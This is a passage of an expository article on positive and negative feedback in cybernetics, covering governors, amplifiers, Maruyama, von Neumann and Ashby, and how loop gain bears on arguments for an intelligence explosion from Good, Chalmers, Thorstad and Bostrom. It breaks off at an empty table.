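# Negative and positive feedback in the growth of machine intelligence

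## The sign, strength and delay of a feedback loop

Feedback occurs when a system's output returns to it as input, either directly or through other variables. The closed path from output back to input is called a feedback loop. In cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, feedback is either negative or positive. Negative feedback reduces a deviation, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a room that has become too cold. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, as when a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker turns a faint hum into a howl.

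The distinction bears on artificial intelligence because developers use AI systems to build better ones. If a more capable system contributes more to its successor, capability feeds back into its own growth, and the loop is positive. Whether a positive loop runs away depends on its strength, which is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop relative to its size before. How fast it runs away also depends on its delay, the time one trip takes. Engineers working on steam engines, radio sets and telephone lines gave these ideas exact meanings long before anyone applied them to AI.

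### Sign

Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) uses the household thermostat as an example of negative feedback, in which a deviation in either direction sets off a change in the opposite direction. The owner sets a temperature. When the room falls below it, the thermostat opens a damper or lets more oil into the furnace, and when the room rises above it, the thermostat cuts the fuel.

James Watt's governor for the steam engine works the same way without electricity. Two balls hang on rods from a shaft that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and a linkage narrows the steam valve. If the engine slows under a heavy load, the balls drop and the valve opens. By 1868 England had more than 75,000 governors, according to the lecture slides *Feedback Control*. Wiener calls this feedback negative because it opposes what the system is already doing.

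In a hall with a badly placed microphone, the feedback is positive. The microphone picks up a sound, the amplifier strengthens it, and the loudspeaker sends it into the room, where the microphone picks it up again. Nothing in the circuit compares the sound with a desired level. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wrote in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that positive feedback "adds to the input signals, it does not correct them."

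In cybernetics, the terms "positive" and "negative" don't imply that feedback is good or bad, unlike at work, where positive feedback is praise and negative feedback is criticism. Positive feedback can be useful or harmful. The encyclopedia article *Positive feedback* gives the example of blood clotting, in which activated platelets release chemicals that activate more platelets, closing the wound. It also lists thermal runaway, in which a hot electronic component passes more current, gets hotter and often destroys itself. Negative feedback can also be useful or harmful, since a thermostat can hold a room at an unhealthy temperature as reliably as at a comfortable one.

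Engineers once disagreed over what made feedback positive or negative. Some called it positive when it raised an amplifier's total amplification, while others called it positive when the returning signal's sign was not reversed. For a weak loop, the two definitions are equivalent.

A feedback loop can also include a person rather than being fully automatic. In Wiener's first mechanical example, a signalman in a railway signal tower pulls levers to move a distant switch. A telltale shows him whether the switch has moved or frozen in place, and he acts on that information.

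### Strength

Engineers call the strength of a feedback loop its loop gain, written here as g. If a disturbance comes back from one trip around the loop at half its size, g is 0.5, or −0.5 if its direction is also reversed. In *Regeneration Theory* (1932), the Bell System engineer Harry Nyquist used the same idea for amplifiers, as the ratio by which the amplifier and its feedback circuit change the current in one round trip.

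Suppose that something pushes a quantity away from its usual level by an amount d and keeps pushing, as when a window stays open or a singer holds a note. After one trip the loop adds gd. That addition goes round in its turn and comes back as g²d, then as g³d, and so on:

total = d + gd + g²d + g³d + …

Multiplying every term by g produces the same series without its first term. Subtracting the second series from the first therefore leaves total × (1 − g) = d, and so

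total = d/(1 − g).

The step is valid only if the terms shrink towards zero, which they do when g is between −1 and 1. Outside that range the formula can still give a number (−10d for g = 1.1), but the running total never settles there. The table shows the running total, as a multiple of d, for five values of g.

| Loop gain g | At first | 1 trip | 2 trips | 3 trips | 4 trips | 5 trips | In the end |
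|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 4.10 | 4.69 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 4.64 | 6.11 | 7.72 | no limit |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| −1.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −0.49 | 1.59 | −0.90 | no limit |

With g = 0.5, the loop doubles the disturbance and then effectively stops. With g = 0.9, it multiplies the disturbance by ten but takes much longer. The total reaches nine tenths of its final value after 21 trips around the loop, compared with three for g = 0.5. With g = 1.1, each addition is a tenth larger than the one before, so the tenth addition is about 2.6 times the original disturbance and the fiftieth is about 117 times.

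Positive feedback with a gain below one amplifies a change, possibly by a very large factor, and then levels off. Popular accounts often miss this. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Feedback*, an entry by J. de Rosnay, says that a positive loop left to itself can only destroy its system, by explosion or by bringing everything to a standstill. The blog post *The Magic of Feedback* equates positive feedback with runaway growth. Both descriptions fit gains above one. One of de Rosnay's own examples, the chain reaction, dies out if each fission sets off, on average, less than one further fission.

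The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 also show how hard it can be to tell the two cases apart early on. After two trips the totals are 2.71 and 3.31. Both have risen fast, and the rise alone doesn't show which loop will level off. The difference is in the size of successive additions, which shrink in the 0.9 loop and grow in the 1.1 loop.

Regenerative radio receivers operated with g just below one. In this design, which Edwin Howard Armstrong patented in 1914, part of the amplified signal returned to the input in step with the incoming signal and strengthened it. *Positive feedback* notes that carefully controlled feedback can multiply the gain of a single-transistor amplifier by 1,000 or more. By the formula, a thousandfold increase requires g = 0.999. At g = 0.998 the increase is only five hundredfold, and at g = 1 the formula no longer applies and the circuit oscillates, producing its own tone, so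 operators had to keep adjusting the set. The same sensitivity affects anyone who tries to estimate g from outside. An estimate of 0.90 implies a tenfold effect, an estimate of 0.99 implies a hundredfold effect, and an estimate of 1 implies no limit.

In a real system, a gain above one produces growth only until something in the loop weakens and g falls. The howl in the hall, for example, grows until the amplifier can deliver no more power. Such a limit takes effect only once the signal is large, so it determines where the growth ends but does not stop it from starting. Nyquist pointed out that if a disturbance grows without limit in an amplifier of constant gain, an amplifier with the same gain for small currents and less for large ones is also unstable.

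By the formula, a disturbance in a negative loop with g = −0.5 settles at two thirds of its original size. Negative feedback of this simple kind shrinks a persistent disturbance but never quite removes it, because the correction lasts only as long as some deviation remains to produce it. *On Governors* (1868), by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, describes the same effect in steam engines. Maxwell called devices like Watt's governor moderators. With a moderator, more driving power still makes the engine run faster, but by much less than it would without one. In his equation, the leftover error equals the excess of driving power over resistance, divided by the strength of the regulator. A true governor, in Maxwell's sense, keeps increasing the resistance for as long as the engine runs too fast, so the correction accumulates and the speed returns to normal.

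Otherwise, a stronger correction would reduce the disturbance, but only if the loop could settle. A gain of −9 would then cut it to a tenth.

### Delay

A signal takes time to go round a feedback loop. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early survey of cybernetics, counts this "natural period" among the features that all feedback systems share. Of two positive loops with the same gain, the one with the shorter delay grows faster. Two loops with g = 1.1 both add a tenth more on each trip than on the trip before, but if a trip takes a day in one and a year in the other, the first makes 365 trips in the time the second makes one. For AI systems that help to build their successors, the delay is the generation time, from one system to the next.

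In a negative loop, delay can make the correction itself a disturbance. In the last row of the table, g = −1.2 and the deviation starts at 1. One trip later, a correction of −1.2 arrives and brings the level to −0.2, slightly past the goal. On the next trip, the loop responds to that reading by replacing the old correction with an upward push of 0.24, which added to the original disturbance of 1 gives 1.24. That reading produces a correction of −1.49. Each correction is in the right direction for the reading that produced it, but the reading is one trip old. The formula gives 0.45 as the level at which the forces would balance, but the loop swings around that level without settling, and each swing is a fifth wider than the last.

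Negative feedback does not guarantee stability. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light. It overshoots, receives a stronger signal from the other side, turns back too hard and finally misses the light. Anyone who tries to restrain a growing process using late information faces the same problem.

Maxwell had worked out the mathematics for governors. A small disturbance to a running engine can grow steadily, die away steadily, swing with growing amplitude or swing with shrinking amplitude, and a good governor must allow only the disturbances that shrink. He wrote that strengthening the governing action generally makes a disturbance subside faster only up to a limit, beyond which it becomes a jerking motion of increasing violence. When Fleeming Jenkin turned up the regulating power of his adjustable governor far enough, the governor began to dance and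 the main shaft to jerk. Maxwell's remedy was to hang a weight in a thick liquid to resist the swings, rather than to weaken the regulator.

The threshold of −1 belongs to a loop that works step by step, where nothing happens until the whole correction arrives. Many loops act continuously. In the simplest of them the level x begins to respond at once and approaches its new value gradually:

T × (rate of change of x) = d − (1 − g)x,

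where T measures how sluggish the response is. With g = −1.2 this loop glides to 0.45d without overshooting, because the correction fades while the deviation fades. With g = −100 it glides to about a hundredth of d, and gets there sooner. A gain above one still runs away, but no negative gain is too strong. Wiener worked through the cases. With one gradual lag of this type in the loop, or two in a row, negative feedback can be as heavy as one likes. With three equal lags in a row a limit appears. With a pure delay, where the signal emerges unchanged after a fixed wait, the limit is a gain of one, which is the result for the step-by-step loop.

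Telephone engineers depended on this difference. Long-distance lines ran many channels through many amplifiers in succession, so the faults of each vacuum tube accumulated along the line (Black, 1934, *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*). Harold Black, a young engineer at Bell Labs, thought of a solution on 2 August 1927 while crossing the Hudson by ferry, and wrote it on a blank page of his newspaper (Kline, 1993, *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier*). He would build an amplifier with far more gain than he needed and return part of the output to the input with its sign reversed.

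Negative feedback gives up some amplification to make the rest steadier. Suppose the tubes in a telephone amplifier multiply a signal by 10,000, and the circuit subtracts a hundredth of the output from the input. The loop gain is −100, and the amplifier as a whole multiplies the signal by 10,000/101, or about 99. If the tubes age until they multiply by only 5,000, the loop gain changes to −50 and the whole amplifier multiplies by 5,000/51, or about 98. The tubes' amplification has halved, but the whole amplifier's has dropped by only about one per cent.

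If a signal is added up over successive trips around a loop with a gain of −100, the terms grow in size from 1 to −100 to 10,000, and the loop appears unstable. Nyquist called this the most obvious method of calculation and explained why it is unsatisfactory for amplifiers. Black's early models sometimes "sang", the engineers' word for breaking into oscillation, and he adopted a design rule to prevent it. Nyquist thought the rule too strict and derived an exact test, now called the Nyquist criterion. Black applied for a patent in 1928 but did not receive it until December 1937. In Kline's judgement, it apparently took so long because the idea contradicted accepted theory.

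A feedback ratio above +1 does not make every circuit unstable. Nyquist's patent *Regenerative amplifier* describes an amplifier that stays stable although the feedback ratio exceeds one and the returning current is in phase at one or more frequencies. The +1 threshold is exact, however, when a disturbance goes round the loop in separate steps. A succession of AI models, each helping to build the next, is more like such steps than like a telephone amplifier. The resemblance is loose, because developers use one model while they are still training another.

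### Purpose as the correction of error

*The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the move from engineering devices to a general science back to a wartime project. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a machine to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one.

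If voluntary movement works like this, Wiener and Bigelow reasoned, it should also fail like an overcorrecting machine. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patient, on trying to pick up a pencil, overshoots and goes into uncontrollable swings. Rosenblueth answered at once that this was a well-known condition called purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. Such a patient sits quietly at rest, but when he tries to drink a glass of water, his hand swings so widely that he spills it on the way to his mouth.

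"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, defines a purposeful act as one that an observer can interpret as directed to a final condition. Reaching such a goal requires negative feedback, since some signal from the goal must at some time direct the behaviour. A torpedo that seeks its target fits the definition, but a clock doesn't, however orderly its motion, because it has no final condition to move towards. A snake may strike at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to alter the movement, and the paper classes such a strike as behaviour without feedback. The definition concerns what an object does in relation to its surroundings, not what, if anything, it feels.

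Wiener named cybernetics in 1947 after the Greek word for steersman. He chose the name partly to honour Maxwell's paper on governors, because "governor" comes from a Latin corruption of the same Greek word. The name fits the early work, which focused on steering. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow noted that engineers also spoke of feedback when an amplifier's output reinforced its input, but they reserved the term for the correction of error. Loops that enlarge deviations received much less attention until Magoroh Maruyama made them a subject in their own right in 1963.

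## Cybernetic models of systems that amplify themselves

Cybernetics took shape after the Second World War among scientists who had worked on applied projects during the war and wanted to discuss what they had learned. According to *Recent Developments in Cybernetics from Cognition to Social Systems* (2019), the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored ten conferences in New York where they could do this. The theme, circular causes and feedback mechanisms, covered both positive and negative feedback. But the devices these scientists knew best were designed to hold a course, a speed or an aim, and engineers mostly encountered positive feedback as a fault, such as the singing of Black's early amplifiers.

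Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, objected that researchers had more or less equated cybernetics with the study of self-regulation. They had one general mathematical model for thermostats, body temperature, automatic steering and even economies. They had done much less on the accumulation of capital, the evolution of species or the growth of international conflicts, where a small accident can build up into a large difference. Maruyama did not think the theory of regulation was wrong, but he considered both kinds of system part of cybernetics because the elements in each influence one another. He named the neglected part "the second cybernetics".

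Maruyama explained in 1987 that by "second" he meant only "different". He had published a mathematical version of the argument in 1960. By 1962 he was "somewhat fed up" with the dominance of Wiener's approach, and he rewrote the paper without the mathematical technicalities, so the version that became widely cited has arrows with plus and minus signs but no quantities. Ten American journals rejected this version before *American Scientist* accepted it.

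### Small kicks and large results

Maruyama borrowed two terms from biology to name processes among elements that influence one another. *Morphostasis* counteracts deviations, and *morphogenesis* amplifies them. Biologists already used "morphostasis" for processes that stabilise a structure and "morphogenesis" for the development of an embryo into an adult, in which new structure appears.

One of Maruyama's examples of morphogenesis is a city that grows on a large plain where all the land is equally good for farming. A farmer happens to open a farm at some spot, an event he calls the initial kick. Others follow, one of them opens a tool shop, the shop becomes a meeting place, and somebody sets up a food stand next to it. The resulting village makes it easier to sell crops, so more farms appear around it, and the farms need more industry in the village. A historian who later looks for a geographical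 advantage to explain the city's location will not find one, because every spot on the plain was alike. The first farmer doesn't explain the city's growth either, since he only opened a farm.

The example contradicts an old principle that similar conditions produce similar effects. Two nearly identical plains can end up with cities in different places. Maruyama stressed that this can happen even in a deterministic world, because the loop enlarges differences that would otherwise be too small to matter.

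Whether a kick has such an effect depends on the loop gain, which he did not discuss. The formula d/(1 − g) applies to a sustained disturbance. A kick happens once, and after n trips round the loop it is gⁿ times its original size. At g = 0.9, about a tenth of it remains after 22 trips, and the plain is becoming uniform again. At g = 1.1, the kick has more than doubled after eight trips and is still growing. A single farm can grow into a city only if the gain exceeds one, at least for a while.

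This may explain advice that Maruyama reports from the economist Gunnar Myrdal, that planners in a poor country should give the economy an initial push and reinforce it for some time, until the amplifying loops take over. The reinforcement makes sense if the gain starts below one and rises as the economy grows, because a push that stopped too early would have almost no lasting effect.

A growing city also restrains the growth of other cities nearby because it needs the surrounding country to support it, so cities end up some distance apart. The plain therefore has both positive and negative feedback loops.

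### Counting the negative links

Maruyama drew a diagram of a city as seven variables linked by arrows. A plus on an arrow means that a change in one variable changes the next in the same direction, and a minus means the opposite direction. More people lead to more modernisation, which increases migration to the city, which adds more people. More people also produce more garbage per area, which increases bacteria, which cause more disease, which reduces the population. Modernisation also improves sanitation, which reduces both bacteria and disease. The ten arrows form four loops, and three of the arrows carry a minus: sanitation to bacteria, sanitation to disease, and disease to population.

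| Loop | Minus signs | Effect on a change in population |
|---|---|---|
| Population → modernisation → migration → population | 0 | enlarges it |
| Population → garbage → bacteria → disease → population | 1 | reduces it |
| Population → modernisation → sanitation → disease → population | 2 | enlarges it |
| Population → modernisation → sanitation → bacteria → disease → population | 2 | enlarges it |

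A loop with no minus signs, or an even number of them, amplifies deviations, and a loop with an odd number counteracts them. Each minus sign reverses the direction of a change, so two of them cancel. For example, better sanitation reduces disease, and less disease means more people. Such a loop also amplifies declines. If people leave, modernisation slows, sanitation gets worse, disease spreads and the population shrinks further.

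To calculate a loop's strength, each arrow needs a number as well as a sign, showing how much one variable changes in response to the one before it. The loop gain is the product of these numbers. Three arrows of 0.9 give a gain of 0.73. Two arrows of 2 and one of 0.1 give only 0.4, so one weak arrow can make the whole loop weak.

If one variable in a chain has no effect on the next, there is no feedback loop, even when things visibly flow in both directions. Maruyama imagined an iron company, Eisen, that buys tools from a tool company, Dexter, which buys iron from Eisen. Dexter can also get iron elsewhere and has many other customers, so neither firm's output depends on the other's. If a shipbuilding industry develops nearby, both firms grow at the same time, and an observer could easily mistake this for a loop. Similarly, an AI laboratory's use of its own models doesn't by itself show that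 a better model leads to a better successor.

All four loops in the diagram pass through population. When loops share a variable and take the same time to complete, their gains add. With illustrative gains of 0.6 for the migration loop, 0.4 and 0.2 for the two sanitation loops, and −0.4 for the garbage loop, the total is 0.8, so a lasting disturbance to the population grows fivefold and levels off. Without the garbage loop, the total would be 1.2, and the disturbance would keep growing. With a garbage loop of −1.5, the total would be −0.3, and the loops together would reduce the disturbance even though three of the four amplify it.

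Maruyama wrote that the behaviour of the whole system "depends on the strength of each loop", but he classified whole systems only as amplifying or counteracting. These categories don't distinguish a total gain of 0.8 from one of 1.2.

Loops can share links as well as variables. The garbage loop and both sanitation loops include the arrow from disease to population. A medicine that made disease half as deadly would halve the gain of all three, to −0.2 for the garbage loop and to 0.2 and 0.1 for the sanitation loops. The total gain would fall from 0.8 to 0.7, even though the medicine had weakened the only loop in the diagram that restrains growth.

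Adding up the gains is also not enough if the loops differ in speed. Maruyama noted that a counteracting loop can produce stability or oscillation, depending on its size and time lag. If the garbage loop, still at −0.4, takes five times as long as the others, the total gain remains 0.8 and the balance point remains five times the disturbance, but the correction arrives late. The deviation climbs past 16 by the tenth trip, falls below zero by the seventeenth, and then swings more and more widely.

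A loop that amplifies growth can begin to limit it as the system gets larger. Capital allows investment, which creates more capital, but as profits rise, income tax takes a larger share until the capital stops growing. Maruyama suspected that distinctive cultures develop in a similar way, first drifting away from their neighbours and then settling into an equilibrium of their own. He gave no method for predicting when the change would come.

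### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

Towns and economies amplify themselves without designing anything, but at the end of his paper Maruyama suggested using amplification in "a machine which invents". The machine would elaborate a hunch. Amplification alone would continue in whatever direction it started, so he wanted to add randomness, to supply new hunches, and counteracting loops, to bring other ideas back to the relevant one. The machine he sketched would improve its ideas but not itself.

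In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether machines could build machines more complex than themselves, and he posed a puzzle. If automaton A can build automaton B, then A must contain a complete description of B and the means to read it and carry it out. A should therefore be more complex than B, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Yet organisms have offspring as complex as themselves, and complexity has increased over long periods of evolution.

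His answer was a design, on paper, for a machine that reproduces itself. About a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in a reservoir in large numbers. Unit A reads an instruction and builds whatever it describes. Unit B copies instructions. A control unit, C, has A build the described machine, has B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If someone inserts an instruction that describes A, B and C together, the machine builds another A, B and C with its own copy of the instruction. The argument isn't circular, because A, B and C are complete before anyone writes the description of them.

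Von Neumann observed that the instruction works roughly like a gene and can mutate. If the instruction also describes an extra device F, the machine makes F as well as copies of itself. A random change in the description of F produces a machine that still reproduces but makes a different device, and its descendants inherit the difference. Random changes elsewhere in the instruction are usually lethal.

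Von Neumann concluded that automata below some minimum complexity can build only automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even build more complex ones. He had no exact definition of complexity, but he meant something like the ability to do difficult things. In 1949 he used a much cruder measure, the number of parts, and guessed that the minimum was in the millions.

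In this model, whether complexity grows or shrinks depends on where the system starts. Suppose, as a toy rule, that each automaton builds one whose complexity is the square of its own, in units where the threshold is 1. A line that starts at 0.9 shrinks to 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43, while one that starts at 1.1 grows to 1.21, 1.46 and 2.14. Von Neumann made a weaker claim, that complexity *can* grow once it is above the threshold.

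A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, makes the idea precise for a quantity called generation rank. In most cases, this rank falls irreversibly from parent to descendant, and an entity can avoid the fall if and only if its rank meets a threshold. The proof establishes when an entity can avoid decline but does not prove growth.

McMullin argues in the 2011 slides *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* that von Neumann's real problem was how machines could keep building more complex machines without any fixed limit. Self-reproduction alone would not solve this problem. It is necessary for Darwinian selection but not sufficient, and it can be trivial. In a grid where every cell next to a 1 becomes a 1, each 1 reproduces itself. Similarly, a computer program does not improve by copying itself from one server to another.

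Measuring how much complexity a process has created is also hard. Maruyama described an imaginary flat organism of coloured square cells, which grows from four short strips of tissue by a few simple rules. Describing the finished pattern takes much more information than describing the rules and starting positions, so he concluded that the interaction of the tissues had generated information. But the rules and starting positions are enough to reproduce the whole pattern, so if complexity means the length of the shortest sufficient recipe, growth has added very little. Neither measure captures what a product can do, which is what matters for machines that build machines.

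Von Neumann's machine builds another builder, which closes the loop that Maruyama's inventing machine leaves open. This is only part of the way to a loop that improves its own improver. New features come from random changes to the instruction, and the harmless changes he described are in F, the by-product. A machine with a better F builds its offspring no better or faster than its parent did. To improve the improver, a change would have to make A, B or C better at building or at finding useful changes. Von Neumann allowed for inherited changes in general but did not show one that did this.

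### Ashby's amplifier of selection

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted a machine that could solve problems too hard for people. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) compared hoping to find a clever enough person to a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves. A workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, but he has a thousand available because engineers learned to use other sources of power. Ashby thought intelligence could be amplified in a similar way.

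W. Ross Ashby treated intelligence as the power of appropriate selection. He argued that producing ideas is easy, because a noisy vacuum tube will in time produce every formula, right or wrong. A mathematician, unlike the tube, can reject the wrong ones. Selection can be measured in bits. Choosing one option from N takes log₂ N bits, so choosing between two takes one bit.

Ashby used the example of a stoker to answer the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. The stoker only lifts coal into a furnace, but the burning coal turns every wheel in the factory. Selection can also happen in two stages. Suppose somebody who needs a plumber knows of only two, Brown and Green, and chooses Green, which is a selection of one bit. That choice leads to a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, when a secretary finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory.

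The amplification in this example relies on somebody having already compiled the directory and put it in order, much as the energy in the coal was already stored. A machine working on an unsolved problem has no such directory and has to search.

Ashby's machine searches by trial and error. The designer specifies a condition, and the machine makes random changes to a system until the condition holds. Ashby had already built a small device of this type, the Homeostat, in which four connected boxes tried settings from about 300,000 random combinations until four needles rested at the centre. Ashby did not know in advance which settings would work. The device contains a negative feedback loop, which stops acting once the needles are in place.

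Such a search might take far too long for larger problems. A problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. But if the machine can settle each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby expected many social and economic problems to break up this way, at least partly, but he conceded that nobody had yet explored the question adequately.

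Ashby's amplifier works in one pass. The designer puts in a little selection and gets out a lot, as an answer to a question about, say, unemployment and crime. The machine doesn't use that answer to improve how it selects. Forward amplification and loop gain are separate quantities, so the amplifier's forward amplification may be huge even though the gain of any self-improving loop is zero.

To close the loop, somebody would have to set the machine the problem of designing a better machine, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good discussed in 1965. Even then, an amplification of 15.6 on one pass would not guarantee the same on the next, because finding a better way to select may be much harder than finding a plumber's number.

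Learning programs are an intermediate case. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* gives the example of a chess program, which can play no better than its programmer if the programmer lists all the good moves, but may come to play better if it instead remembers its successes and failures. This creates a feedback loop, because the results of past games affect how the program plays later ones. But the way the program learns from a game can stay the same throughout, in which case the loop improves its play but not its method of learning.

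### Rates, thresholds and end points

These models do not give a rate of growth. The arrows in Maruyama's diagrams have no durations, and von Neumann did not specify how long his automaton takes to build its successor. Ashby estimated times, but only for finding one answer. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 equation for world population was an exception within cybernetics, since it gave a date at which the population would become infinite.

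Maruyama came closest to the question of speed when he discussed evolution, drawing on the geneticist Sewall Wright. His discussion implies that stronger amplification can slow progress over the long run. In a small population with a high mutation rate, mating quickly amplifies chance deviations. But the new traits may spread before the species finds an environment that suits them, and the species may then become extinct or reach a point where it can change no further. On this account, evolution is fastest where several colonies have moderate mutation rates and occasionally exchange members.

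The thresholds are equally hard to use. Maruyama wrote of a "sufficient initial push" without saying how large it must be. Von Neumann argued that a minimum complexity exists, but without an agreed measure of complexity, nobody can work out how far a particular machine is above or below it.

Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Deviation Amplifying Feedback* lists three ways growth can end: the system disintegrates, it reaches a new limit, or its structure has to change. The entry does not give the conditions for each. Von Neumann's automata have no end point because the reservoir holds a large supply of parts. With a finite supply, they would stop when the parts ran out, however complex they had become. Maruyama's organism of coloured cells stops growing after 44 steps. Its rules do not change, but its tissues have no empty squares left to grow into.

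## The intelligence explosion as a positive feedback argument

Ashby's amplifier did not use its answers to improve itself. I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, proposed to close that loop by putting a "good enough" machine to work on designing an even better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur. People usually quote a later version, from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which many writers date to 1965. It runs as follows:

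1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first line is a definition, the second is hard to dispute, and the third follows from the first two. But the claim that a machine "could design even better machines" does not by itself imply that "there would unquestionably be an explosion".

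The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) shows in *The Singularity* that part of the gap is easy to fill. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines people can design. Because it designs better than any person, it can produce a machine better than the best that people could produce, and therefore better than itself. The next round is harder to justify. The second machine can design a better third machine only if it is a better designer than the first, and Good's definition compares machines only with people. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes this repetition as implicit in the argument.

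Even with the repetition, the premises establish only that the feedback is positive. Suppose the first machine exceeds its human designers by one unit of ability, the second exceeds the first by half a unit, the third exceeds the second by a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is as much as two units better than the human designers. This is the loop with a gain of 0.5. If each margin were a tenth larger than the one before, ability would grow without limit. Good's premises are consistent with both cases, and also with machines that each take a century to design the next.

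### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers recasts the argument as three premises, each leading to the next. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that AI will soon (within decades) lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

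Each premise holds only if there are no defeaters, Chalmers's term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters could include war, a shortage of resources, a legal ban or a lack of interest. The condition is needed because a machine that is able to design another might not do so.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on the method that produced the AI. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but there is no obvious way to extend that method to greater intelligence. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no cleverer. Chalmers finds machine learning more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

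The feedback comes in the step from AI+ to AI++. Here Chalmers adds the assumption that Good left out, and calls it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. To state it exactly, let G(x) be the ability of a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest ability of any system that x can create. If a is more able than b, the thesis requires that

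G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Suppose that people can create a system 10 per cent more able than themselves. According to the thesis, that system can create one at least 10 per cent more able than itself, and after n generations ability has grown by a factor of at least 1.1ⁿ. A hundredfold increase therefore takes at most 49 generations, or at most seven if the first system is twice as able as people.

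In feedback terms, the thesis is that the loop gain is at least one when the disturbance is measured as a percentage improvement in intelligence. Chalmers also describes how it might fail. A 10 per cent increase might lead to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then to 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gain is then a half, and intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

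Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he finds the thesis plausible. He suggests that a 10 per cent increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's ability by much more than 10 per cent. He gives the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability seems only slightly greater than an average person's, but that small difference allowed him to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

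David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large returns will continue through many generations. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer. And it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, which the feedback loop requires.

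These objections seriously weaken the example. Thorstad's wider case is that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow component can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits eventually apply. He regards the scarcity of ideas as a feature of the problem, so using machines as researchers would not remove it. But he does not deny that returns may be proportionate for a while, and his case is stronger against forty-nine generations of proportionate returns than against seven.

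Chalmers has two replies. First, the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++. Second, even if returns in intelligence diminish, a large increase in speed could still produce some of the effects of an explosion. He treats a "speed explosion", in which AI systems design faster processors and then work faster on the next ones, as a separate argument. It concerns the delay in the feedback loop, not the size of each improvement.

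The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Suppose successive systems score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some scale, each doubling the last. On a base-two logarithmic scale, the same systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4, with increases of 100, 50 and 33 per cent. The thesis holds on the first scale but not on the second. Chalmers concedes the point and restricts the argument to measures that match our intuitions about intelligence. Intuition is not much help with large numbers, however. Thorstad notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent.

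Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. An explosion in programming ability would bring an explosion in scientific reasoning, for example, only if the two were closely enough connected. This version is easier to test, because programming ability is easier to measure than intelligence. But it also allows some abilities, perhaps including wisdom, to lag far behind during an explosion.

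### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), expressed the strength of the loop as a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one further unit of improvement. The formula is true almost by definition, since recalcitrance can be calculated by dividing the effort by the resulting improvement. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on how the two quantities change as the system's intelligence, I, increases.

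Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, splits optimisation power into a fixed contribution from people and a contribution from the system that grows in proportion to I. As an illustration, let both contributions equal 1 at the start, so that optimisation power is 1 + I, and let recalcitrance R also start at 1. Then

rate of change of I = s(1 + I)/R,

where s sets the time scale. With s = 0.0385 per month, the three cases below all start at the same speed and differ only in what happens to recalcitrance.

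| Recalcitrance as I rises | I doubles after | I is tenfold after | I is a thousandfold after |
|---|---|---|---|
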